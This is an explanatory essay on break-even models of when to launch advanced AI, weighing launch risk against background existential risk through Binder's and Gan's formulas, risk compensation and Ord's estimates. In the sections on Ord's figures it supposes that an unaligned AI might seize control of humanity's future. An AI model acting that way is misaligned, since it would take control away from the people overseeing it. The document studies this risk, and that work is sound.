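# Break-even models of AI delay and background existential risk

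## What is at stake when advanced AI is delayed?

Break-even models of AI delay are simple mathematical models of the best time to launch advanced AI. "Advanced AI" here means systems, variously called artificial general intelligence, transformative AI or superintelligence, that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and perhaps far better. Launching such a system could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and waiting gives researchers more time to make it safe. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike during the delay, and a safe advanced AI might have prevented it. Modellers compare these two dangers to find the break-even point, where one more year of delay adds as much risk as it removes.

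The argument for speed assumes that developers succeed in aligning an advanced AI, so that it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) suggests that such a system might protect humanity from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by devising protective technologies, or by helping people settle in space so that civilisation would outlast the Earth. It could also improve humanity's chances of safely handling other dangerous new technologies, such as synthetic biology. If this is right, delaying the system prolongs humanity's exposure to these risks.

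The argument for delay depends on how likely the same supposition is to hold. If nobody has worked out how to align the system before launch, the launch itself may cause a catastrophe. An extra year of research makes that less likely, but by how much is hard to estimate.

The argument for speed also assumes that an aligned AI would end the other threats. McAleese defines an aligned superintelligence as one that is no danger itself and is powerful enough to remove every other danger. This seems to settle the question too quickly, since the governments concerned might never let a system prevent a nuclear war, even if it could. Still, the simplest versions of most break-even models adopt the premise because it makes the case for speed as strong as possible.

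Other technologies can involve the same tradeoff. A geoengineering project might permanently reduce the danger from climate change, but it might also cause a disaster if the engineers made a mistake. Waiting prolongs the climate risk but gives people time to make the project safer.

### Existential catastrophe, state risk and transition risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, and the philosopher Toby Ord made it the subject of his book *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples of existential catastrophes that people survive. In one, a disaster destroys civilisation and damages the environment so badly that humans live as foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and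 nobody can ever remove it.

The definition of existential catastrophe excludes a nuclear war that killed a billion people if the survivors eventually rebuilt. So the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is lower, probably much lower, than the yearly chance of a nuclear war. The definition also excludes deaths from ordinary causes during the delay. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people alive now, those deaths are a serious harm of delay. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists this as a reason to favour speed.

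The models rest on a distinction that also comes from Bostrom's book. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk, Ord's preferred term for what Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from moving from one condition to another. An asteroid strike is the standard example of a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that if nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

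The first launch of a superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk. McAleese describes it as a spike. Total risk jumps at the launch and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI can now prevent others. Humanity faces this risk once, whether the launch comes in 2030 or 2050. The date may change the height of the spike, and the case for delay depends on a later launch making it lower.

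In his questions to Ord, Fitch offered the rule of thumb that state risks should be dealt with as fast as possible and transition risks managed as sustainably as possible. The two parts of this rule don't conflict for most dangers, but they do for advanced AI, because launching it is both the proposed remedy for the state risks and the transition itself. The EA Forum entry is more careful about transition risks, with no general presumption for or against postponing a transition, because the right answer depends on the particular risk.

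Actual threats are harder to sort into the two kinds than the definitions suggest. The EA Forum entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, but McAleese counts nuclear war and climate change, which are both human-made, as state risks. He counts synthetic biology and nanotechnology as step risks, but he also worries that such technology could one day let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. That danger would persist after the technology arrived, as a state risk does.

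For the question of delay, a risk's label matters less than whether waiting exposes humanity to it. Break-even models therefore combine every cause of existential catastrophe other than the launch of advanced AI into a single state risk. McAleese's discussion shows that this simplification hides the effect of the order in which technologies arrive. Humanity might face only the danger from AI if AI comes first, but would have to survive the other technologies as well if AI comes last. This is a reason to develop AI sooner, but doing so leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers Bostrom's "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the order changes without AI arriving sooner.

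### Hazard rates and the survival formula

The background hazard, written λ (lambda), is the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than the launch of advanced AI, given that none has happened yet. If λ were, for example, 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through one year would be 0.999, and the chance of getting through two would be 0.999 × 0.999. Each further year multiplies the chance by 0.999 again.

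Real dangers do not arrive in yearly lumps, so modellers usually let the risk run continuously. Write S for the probability that humanity has survived so far. In a very short stretch of time dt, that probability shrinks by λ × S × dt: the hazard applies only to the worlds in which people are still around. The solution of this equation, starting from certain survival at time zero, is

S(T) = e^(−λT)

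where T is the number of years and e is the constant 2.718… If the hazard changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly hazards takes the place of λT.

With λ at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe can only happen once. The difference is negligible for a delay of a few years, so multiplying is accurate enough. Over 1,000 years, however, multiplying gives a 100% chance of catastrophe, while the formula gives about 63%.

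The formula also implies that the chance of survival goes to zero as T grows if λ never falls below some fixed positive level, however small. So if only advanced AI could ever lower the hazard, even a very dangerous launch is better for humanity's long-run prospects than never launching. This argument doesn't determine when the launch should happen, and it is a strong assumption that nothing else could lower the hazard.

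Estimates of λ are what Ord calls evidential probabilities, judgements based on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning. He told Fitch that researchers can run hundreds of trials to study an outcome with a one percent chance, but nobody can learn from repeated existential catastrophes. Natural threats are a partial exception, since humanity has survived them for some two hundred thousand years. For human-made threats, the record goes back only to the atomic bomb.

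### Percentages and percentage points

A fall in risk from 10% to 9% is an absolute fall of one percentage point and a relative fall of 10%. Writers on AI delay use both measures, sometimes without saying which, and the choice can change the answer considerably.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by "approximately 1%". He must mean one percentage point, since he adds that the problem would take about 50 years to solve, and a 50% risk falling by one point a year reaches zero in 50 years. If each year removed 1% of the remaining risk instead, the risk would still be about 30% after 50 years.

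Break-even models usually express safety progress as γ (gamma), the proportion by which transition risk falls each year. If γ is 10%, a transition risk of 50% falls by five percentage points in the first year, while a risk of 1% falls by only a tenth of a point. The background hazard adds roughly the same number of points of risk every year. So if γ is constant, each year of delay reduces transition risk by less than the year before, and at some stage the reduction is smaller than the background risk added by waiting.

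### Why showing that a risk exists settles nothing

In much of the public argument about AI timing, one side shows that AI could be catastrophic and the other shows that the world without it is dangerous. Both can be right. If misaligned AI could kill everyone, the transition risk is above zero, and if an engineered pandemic could do the same, λ is above zero, but neither fact is enough to decide whether to wait.

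A large risk from launching AI does not by itself justify delay. Suppose a launch carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, no research is making it safer, λ is again 0.1%, and a successful launch would end all other threats. Launching now gives a 50% chance of long-run survival. Launching a year later gives 0.999 × 0.5, or 49.95%, because the world must first survive the extra year. The earlier launch is therefore slightly better, though its odds are still appalling. If the world never launched, its chance of surviving to year T would be e^(−0.001T), which stays above 50% for nearly 700 years, so this result matters only to people who care about what happens after that.

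In a very dangerous world, where λ is 2% a year and a year of research cuts the transition risk from 40% to 35%, launching now gives a 60% chance of survival. Waiting a year gives 0.98 × 0.65, or 63.7%. So waiting is still better, even though the background risk is twenty times higher than before.

Both cases depend on how much each risk changes over the year. By McAleese's test, delay is better if the year adds less risk from other sources than it removes from AI, and hurrying is better if it adds more. Testing a single year can mislead, however. If alignment research will produce nothing for four years and then a breakthrough in the fifth, each of the first four years looks wasted on its own, though waiting all five may be well worth it.

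According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI, and this was a big part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware undesirable. The same notes include an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect something like 10^22 stars, and nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation that has spread among them. So at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something probably stops civilisations at about our stage. It is unlikely to be a runaway AI of the kind Bostrom describes, because an AI that colonised the universe would be as visible as a civilisation that did so. Other dangers, particularly those that come before AI, would then deserve more worry than they get.

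The objection is interesting but I'd put limited weight on it.

Readers in the group's discussion replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading into space, which would look the same to distant observers, and that the known risks do not seem deadly enough to account for much of the filter. Even if the argument is sound, it does not give a yearly rate, because a filter ahead of us could lie in the next decade or thousands of years away, and these imply very different values of λ. It also does not estimate how fast alignment research lowers the transition risk, which the test also requires.

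### Why the question is live in 2026

For most of its history, the question of what is at stake in delaying advanced AI was discussed by philosophers and forum writers, and nobody with the power to delay AI was proposing to do so. That changed in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

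The heads of the companies followed on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. An essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prompted the endorsements. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Amodei argued that AI capabilities are advancing too fast for safeguards and governance to keep up.

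By the end of November, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining one new system by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei also wanted the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily. On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

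At an illustrative background hazard of 0.1% a year, the survival formula implies that a six-week pause adds a little over 0.01 percentage points of risk, or about 1 in 8,700. If six weeks of safety work lowers the transition risk by clearly more than that, the pause improves the overall chance of survival. This assumes that the launch moves back by the full six weeks, which one company's pause may not achieve. Amodei said that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and *Pacing the Frontier* gives competitive pressure as the reason no company or country can easily slow down alone.

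## When does another year of delay pay for itself?

Damon Binder built a model to answer this question in 2021. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls it "a minimalist timing model" and places it among earlier work that mostly took the impersonal view, which counts the lives of all possible future people. Binder's model has two inputs, the background hazard λ and the transition risk p(T), which is the chance that a launch in year T ends in catastrophe.

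Humanity gets a good outcome from a launch in year T only if it survives until then and the launch goes well. The chance of surviving the wait is e^(−λT), from the survival formula, and the chance that the launch goes well is 1 − p(T). Multiplying them gives the chance of a good outcome, V(T):

V(T) = e^(−λT) × (1 − p(T))

Waiting shrinks the first factor and, if safety research is working, raises the second. The planner chooses T only to maximize V(T).

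### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for danger after a successful launch, because Binder assumed, as McAleese does, that an aligned superintelligence permanently ends the background hazard. The model treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so a world destroyed by a pandemic in year five counts as zero, as does one destroyed by a misaligned AI on launch day. Binder set aside futures worse than extinction, such as ones full of suffering. Anyone who thinks a failed launch is likelier than a pandemic to lead to such a future should want to wait longer than the formula implies. The model also treats all good outcomes as equally good, so the result doesn't depend on who launches the system or what kind of society follows.

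Binder also treated whatever happens before the launch as negligible beside the future. If a good future could last for millions of years, twenty more years of ordinary life beforehand hardly change the total. The only downside of waiting a year is therefore the chance that something else destroys humanity during that year. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk. Binder's calculation leaves out deaths from old age and disease during the wait, though Bostrom's 2026 model counts them.

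Finally, the launch in the model is a single event that the planner can trigger at will. Binder thought this less restrictive than it looks. An attempt to build superintelligence might fail, but if little is lost by failing, that chance reduces the expected benefit or harm of an attempt without changing which of the two it is. Bostrom, who also models one discrete launch, expects the reasoning to carry over to gradual deployment. I worry more about the assumption of a planner, because the model gives the best date for someone who can choose it, and in 2026 nobody can do that alone.

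### The break-even condition

Suppose a system is ready and the planner is considering one more year of safety work. The benefit is the number of percentage points by which p falls over the year. The cost comes from the background hazard, but λ overstates it slightly. A nuclear war in the extra year only destroys a good future if the launch would otherwise have succeeded, and that is true in a share 1 − p of cases. So the cost is λ(1 − p), and delay raises the chance of a good outcome as long as

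yearly fall in p > λ(1 − p)

Calculus gives the same result. The rate at which V changes with T is

V′(T) = e^(−λT) × [−p′(T) − λ(1 − p(T))]

where p′(T) is the rate of change of p, a negative number while safety improves. The factor in front is always positive, so the bracket determines whether waiting helps.

A year of delay easily passes this test in the earlier example of a dangerous world, where λ is 2% and a year of research cuts the launch risk from 40% to 35%. The research adds five percentage points to the chance of survival, while the background risk during that year subtracts about 2% × 60%, or 1.2 points.

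Because of the factor 1 − p, waiting loses less when the launch is more dangerous. With λ at 0.1% a year, the background risk during a year's delay lowers the chance of survival by 0.09 points if p is 10%, but by only 0.01 points if p is 90%. Since 1 − p can't exceed one, this loss is never more than λ. So if a year of work lowers the launch risk by more than λ, here a tenth of a point, waiting that year is right whatever p is.

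Bostrom describes Binder's optimum as the point where "the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard". This is correct but easy to misread, because "proportional" refers to the chance of success, not the risk. If a year of delay cuts p from 10% to 9%, the risk falls by a tenth, but the chance of success rises only from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of about 1.1%. The 1.1% is what should be compared with λ, the background hazard. Using the 10% instead would overstate the value of the year ninefold.

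### From the condition to a launch date

To get a date, the model needs a forecast of how p falls. Binder assumed exponential progress at a constant rate γ:

p(T) = p0 × e^(−γT)

Here p0 is the risk of launching today. The yearly fall in p is then γp. At break-even the two sides of the condition are equal:

γp = λ(1 − p)

Moving the λp term to the left gives (γ + λ)p = λ, and so the launch threshold is

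p* = λ / (λ + γ)

The planner should wait while p is above p* and launch once it falls below. As p falls, the gain from another year of delay shrinks and the loss slowly grows, so the two can be equal at only one value of p. The earlier problem of years without progress before a breakthrough doesn't arise here, but only because a smooth exponential decline rules out breakthroughs.

The result is easier to remember as odds. Dividing p* by 1 − p* gives λ/γ, so at the threshold the odds of catastrophe equal the background hazard divided by the rate of safety progress. If the rate of safety progress is a hundred times the background hazard, the planner should launch once the odds of catastrophe fall to 1 to 100.

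The best launch date is the moment when p has fallen from p0 to p*. Setting p0 × e^(−γT) equal to p* and taking logarithms gives

T* = (1/γ) × ln(p0 / p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p0 is already below p*, the planner should launch at once.

### Binder's case

In Binder's example, a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year put the threshold p* at 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. If launching today carries a 10% risk, the wait T* is 10 × ln(10.1), or about 23 years. The following table shows how the balance shifts during the wait.

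| Years of delay | Risk of the launch itself | Gain from waiting (points a year) | Cost of waiting (points a year) | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 3.3% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.4% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.10 | 9.5% |

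Launching at the best date reduces total risk from 10% to about 3.3%. About 2.3 points of that come from 23 years of background risk, and about one point comes from the launch.

The first decade of delay delivers about four-fifths of the reduction in total risk. Total risk changes little near the optimum, staying below 3.8% for any delay between 15 and 35 years. The model therefore supports waiting a decade much more strongly than it supports waiting 23 years rather than 18.

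### If safety improves more slowly

If γ is 2% a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to 0.001 / 0.021, or about 4.8%, because each further year of work reduces launch risk by less. Humanity therefore accepts a more dangerous launch. The best delay lengthens to about 37 years, but total risk falls only from 10% to about 8.2%, a much smaller reduction than before.

Slower progress doesn't always mean a longer wait, as the next table shows for the same 10% starting risk and 0.1% background hazard.

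| Rate of safety progress (γ) | Launch threshold (p*) | Best delay (T*) | Total risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 0.2% | 8 years | 1.0% |
| 10% a year | 1.0% | 23 years | 3.3% |
| 5% a year | 2.0% | 33 years | 5.1% |
| 2% a year | 4.8% | 37 years | 8.2% |
| 1% a year | 9.1% | 10 years | just under 10% |
| 0.9% a year or less | 10% or more | none | 10% |

The longest worthwhile delays, about 38 years, occur when progress is moderate, with γ at roughly 2.5%. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. Bostrom finds the same pattern when he counts the deaths of people now alive.

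On these figures, it is also risky to use Binder's 1% as a general safety standard. Suppose a government decides to wait until launch risk falls to 1% because it believes γ is 10%, but γ is actually 2%. Reaching 1% would take about 116 years, and the total risk would be about 11.8%, which is worse than launching on the first day. If the government had instead committed to launching after 23 years, the total risk would have been about 8.4%, barely above the lowest achievable. In this example, at least, a mistake about γ adds far more risk when the government commits to a threshold than when it commits to a date.

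### Delay when the danger is already running

In Binder's model safety improves simply because time passes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, generalises the break-even condition so that safety progress depends on what a laboratory does with the time. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan then works out the value of pausing for a month at each point:

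value of a month = mA − w

A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard while development is paused. The product mA corresponds to Binder's γp. But w also comes from AI, because the laboratory's current model stays in use during the pause and may itself cause a catastrophe.

At the start of the period, A is about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and m is about 0.086. The benefit of a month's pause is then about 0.119 and the loss about 0.002, so the benefit is roughly fifty times the loss. By month 15.9 the value of pausing is negative, because the model in use has become dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

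That date depends on how the laboratory uses the pause. If it moves its computing power from capability research to safety research, a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, learning runs at half the usual speed and a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8. If there is no safety progress, m is zero and a pause at any date only adds exposure.

Gan took the 75% and other inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The precise months therefore deserve little trust. The timing of a delay still seems likely to matter as well as its length, and Binder's single launch date cannot capture the effect of timing. However, Gan finds that a later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge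 goes out of date.

### Why the starting risk changes the date and not the threshold

The starting risk p0 appears in the formula for T* but not in the formula for p*, because the condition compares the risk of launching at a given time with the risk of launching a year later, however high the risk was at the start. Two people who put today's risk at 10% and 50% but agree about λ and γ should therefore both favor launching when the risk reaches about 1%. The first would expect that to take 23 years and the second about 39. Each doubling of p0 adds ln(2)/γ years to the wait, or about seven in Binder's case.

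Even a terrible starting risk doesn't lead to a permanent ban in this model. By year T the background hazard alone has cut humanity's chance of survival to e^(−λT), and perfect safety research cannot raise V(T) above that. Launching today gives a chance of 1 − p0. Once e^(−λT) drops below 1 − p0, a launch at that date is worse than a launch today would have been, however safe it has become. So the best delay can never be longer than

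(1/λ) × ln(1 / (1 − p0))

With λ at 0.1%, the limit is about 105 years for a starting risk of 10% and about 4,600 years for a starting risk of 99%, whatever the value of γ. As noted earlier, a lasting hazard means the planner launches eventually, and the limit gives a date by which that happens. If λ were zero, p* would also be zero and the planner would wait forever.

I find the 4,600-year figure more useful as a warning about the model than as advice. The model produces it by giving no weight to the thousands of years of human life before the launch, which few people would accept over such a long period.

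### Rational gambles and selfish ones

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. With eight billion people alive, even a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and in the model humanity's whole future is also at stake. The planner accepts the risk only because waiting is also risky, and another year of delay would by then add more danger than it removed.

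The same formulas also support long delays. In Binder's case, a planner facing a 10% risk today should reject the gamble for more than two decades. Anyone who cites the model to show that a 1% risk is acceptable also has to accept the wait needed to bring the risk down to 1%.

Binder was more troubled by what happens when someone other than a planner acting for humanity makes the decision. Most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals, than about humanity's. A government under threat of nuclear war can be destroyed in many ways that humanity would survive, so the hazard it cares about is larger than λ.

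Suppose the government puts its own risk of destruction at 1% a year. With γ still at 10%, its threshold is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9.1%, so starting from a launch risk of 10%, it would launch within a year. Humanity's total risk would then be about 9.2%, nearly three times the 3.3% it would face if the launch waited the full 23 years. The government could still choose the early date without any mistake in reasoning, because waiting 23 years would raise its own chance of destruction from 10% to about 21%.

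### When safety work brings the launch forward

The gap between the two thresholds creates what Binder called a risk compensation effect, in which publishing a safety improvement could increase existential risk. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the launch risk from 20% to 8%, humanity's planner would use it and keep waiting for the risk to fall to 1%. But the threatened government would launch, because the risk is now below its 9.1% threshold.

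Even without the technique, ordinary progress would have brought the risk from 20% to 9.1% in about eight years, and the government would have launched then, at a higher risk than the 8% with the technique. The technique therefore does harm only if something would have restrained the government in the meantime. Suppose an international agreement in five years would have held every launch to humanity's threshold. Without the technique, the government would have launched after about 30 years, at a total risk of about 3.9%, instead of immediately at 8%. So the case against publishing depends on how likely such restraint is, which Binder's formula does not include.

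Even humanity's own planner compensates for lower risk, though more mildly. If the starting risk in Binder's case is halved from 10% to 5%, the planner's best response is to launch about seven years sooner at the same 1% risk. Total risk falls by much less than half, from about 3.3% to 2.6%, because the planner uses the improvement to launch earlier. By contrast, permanently speeding up safety research (raising γ) lowers the launch risk, p*.

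*Notes on risk compensation* traces the general idea to Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The post also models a single AI laboratory that responds to safety work by deploying a more capable system rather than by launching earlier. If C is the system's capability and W is the amount of safety work outsiders have done, the chance of survival is e^(−C/W). The laboratory values catastrophe at zero, life without the AI at k, and survival with the AI at C + k.

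The laboratory chooses C to maximize e^(−C/W) × (C + k). The best choice is C = W − k, or no deployment if W is less than k. When k is zero, the laboratory increases capability in proportion to safety work, so the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much work outsiders do.

When k is positive, which the post describes as the more typical case, extra safety work makes survival less likely because it makes the laboratory willing to deploy. At W = k the laboratory deploys nothing and survival is certain. At W = 2k it deploys, and the chance of survival is about 61%, falling to about 41% at W = 10k. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash.

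Aeroplanes also show where risk compensation stops. Once they were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes. The laboratory model produces extreme results because it assumes that value rises in proportion to capability without limit. If value has a limit, users near it gain almost nothing by trading extra safety for more capability. By contrast, the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in motor racing, where a little more speed can decide who wins.

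AI companies are probably more like racing drivers than airline pilots at present, because a more capable model can bring a large commercial advantage. *Notes on risk compensation* leaves open how large risk compensation is in AI. But it suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes models more reliable, may already have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable systems than they otherwise would have.

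## How large is the background risk each year?

Binder's launch threshold is λ/(λ + γ), so a tenfold increase in the background hazard raises the acceptable launch risk roughly ninefold. His 0.1% a year was only an example. The fullest attempt at a real figure is Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives his best guess at the chance that each major danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Michael Aird copied these guesses into a public database of existential-risk estimates, which he last updated in May 2020.

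| Cause | Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
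| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord rounded the risk in each row, so the rows don't combine to exactly 1 in 6 (16.7%). Multiplying the chances of escaping each danger and subtracting the result from 1 gives a total risk of 17.8%.

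He also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the deaths. If warming this century made a collapse in 2300 unavoidable, he would count it toward this century's risk. That suits break-even models, because a year of delay is harmful if humanity loses its future during that year, even if nobody notices until later.

### How Ord arrived at the figures

Ord explained the reasoning behind his table in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The table contains his own judgements about whether humanity would recover, whereas the body of the book reports scientific figures, such as astronomers' odds of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth. He did not expect the evidence in the book to compel readers to accept his judgements, but he thought it almost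 irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

Estimates of natural risk have the best support. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and if natural disasters had carried a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in a billion. A 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, listed by Aird, uses this record to show that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 100,000. Based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*, the rate is probably below 1 in a million a year, which is the rate implied by Ord's table.

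Wiblin objected that only survivors can look back on a record of survival. If natural disasters had wiped out 99% of species like ours, the rest would still see a clean record. Ord replied that the length of the record is informative. If the risk were high, nearly everyone asking the question would live early in their species' history, and very few would live 2,000 centuries into it. Koehler pointed out that a much younger species might not be clever enough to ask, and Ord accepted that this complicates the argument.

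The survival record is far less useful for human-made dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and they would have had a 5% chance of surviving this long even if the risk were 3.7% a year, so the record rules out only very high annual risks.

Ord estimated the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 by multiplying two guesses, a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. For the AI row, he multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future.

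Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 300 times his figure for natural ones, because their makers may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host only sometimes helps them do so. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that little of the risk comes from research that makes existing diseases more dangerous in the laboratory, since even an escaped strain would struggle to kill everyone. He worried more about military programmes, and about cults that want to end the world but have far fewer resources. These are good reasons for a much higher figure than the natural one, but they don't determine whether it should be 1 in 30 or 1 in 300.

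Ord argues from history that some of the worst dangers of the next century are probably still unknown. Scientists identified many of today's dangers only recently, and people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict them. He also asked why his figure for these unforeseen risks was not higher, and said he was perhaps less able to defend it against that criticism.

### How firmly he holds them

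Ord wrote in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post also written in connection with Convergence Analysis, calls this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It suggests, half-jokingly, that the estimates could be off by a factor of 10 to 50.

Koehler noticed that the more unprecedented a danger is, the higher Ord rates it in the table. Ord agreed that the two are connected, because a long record can show that a rate is low and a new technology has no such record. He added that a little new evidence could change the large, uncertain figures most.

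Koehler then asked Ord why he didn't start with a low estimate and raise it only when strong evidence arrived. Ord answered that a sceptical starting point may be useful in scientific debate, for example to guard against false positives, but that a rational person should start with the most realistic estimate. Koehler objected that this could lead to endless worry, since people are most uncertain about things they haven't thought of. Ord accepted that a danger needs some positive argument behind it, and said he would worry much less about AI if there weren't specific reasons to think it might seize control.

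That answer works for AI and engineered pandemics, where people can describe how the catastrophe would happen. It cannot support the 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks, which nobody can describe in that way. That estimate depends entirely on the argument from past surprises, none of which has permanently ended a civilisation.

### From a century to a year

To find λ, leave out AI and combine the other rows. The chance of escaping all of them is

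0.9667 × 0.9667 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.913

The first three factors cover engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks. The cubed factor covers nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and the squared factor covers natural risks and natural pandemics. The product is 0.913, which means an 8.7% risk over the century. Solving the survival formula for the annual rate gives λ = −ln(0.913)/100, or about 0.09% a year.

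Ord's rounded total gives nearly the same answer. The probability of escaping every risk is 5/6, and the probability of escaping AI risk is 9/10. Dividing the first by the second gives a 92.6% chance of escaping the other causes, which leaves a 7.4% risk from them, or about 0.08% a year.

| Source of the background hazard | Yearly rate | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 37% |
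| Unforeseen human-made risks | 0.034% | 37% |
| Other human-made risks | 0.020% | 22% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.003% | 3% |
| Natural risks and natural pandemics | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| Total | 0.091% | |

The dangers that feature most in public argument about delay add little to the hazard. Nuclear war accounts for about 1% of it, while over a third comes from causes that nobody has identified. The "other" row covers lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls it surprising that the "other" and "unforeseen" rows are 20 and 33 times as large as the nuclear war row, but offers no alternative figures.

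Leaving out the three large rows gives a yearly hazard of about 0.003%, nearly thirty times lower than with them. McAleese uses this figure for state risks. He treats the three large rows as step risks from future technologies and puts them at about 8% a century. They still belong in λ, which covers every cause except AI. But a technology that arrives in 2080 adds no risk to a delay from 2030 to 2031, so its contribution depends on its arrival date, which the table doesn't give.

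### Ord's revisions in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how the main risks had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and pandemic and AI risk had shown no clear overall change in either direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far.

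Extreme climate outcomes now look less likely. Emissions are well below the worst path scientists had modelled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord expected warhead stockpiles to grow. His 2020 figure was low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway by which a war with the arsenals of that time would cause extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

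Neither change has much effect on λ. If the nuclear risk were ten times Ord's original figure, the background hazard would rise only from 0.091% to 0.100% a year. Removing climate change would lower it by 0.001 percentage points.

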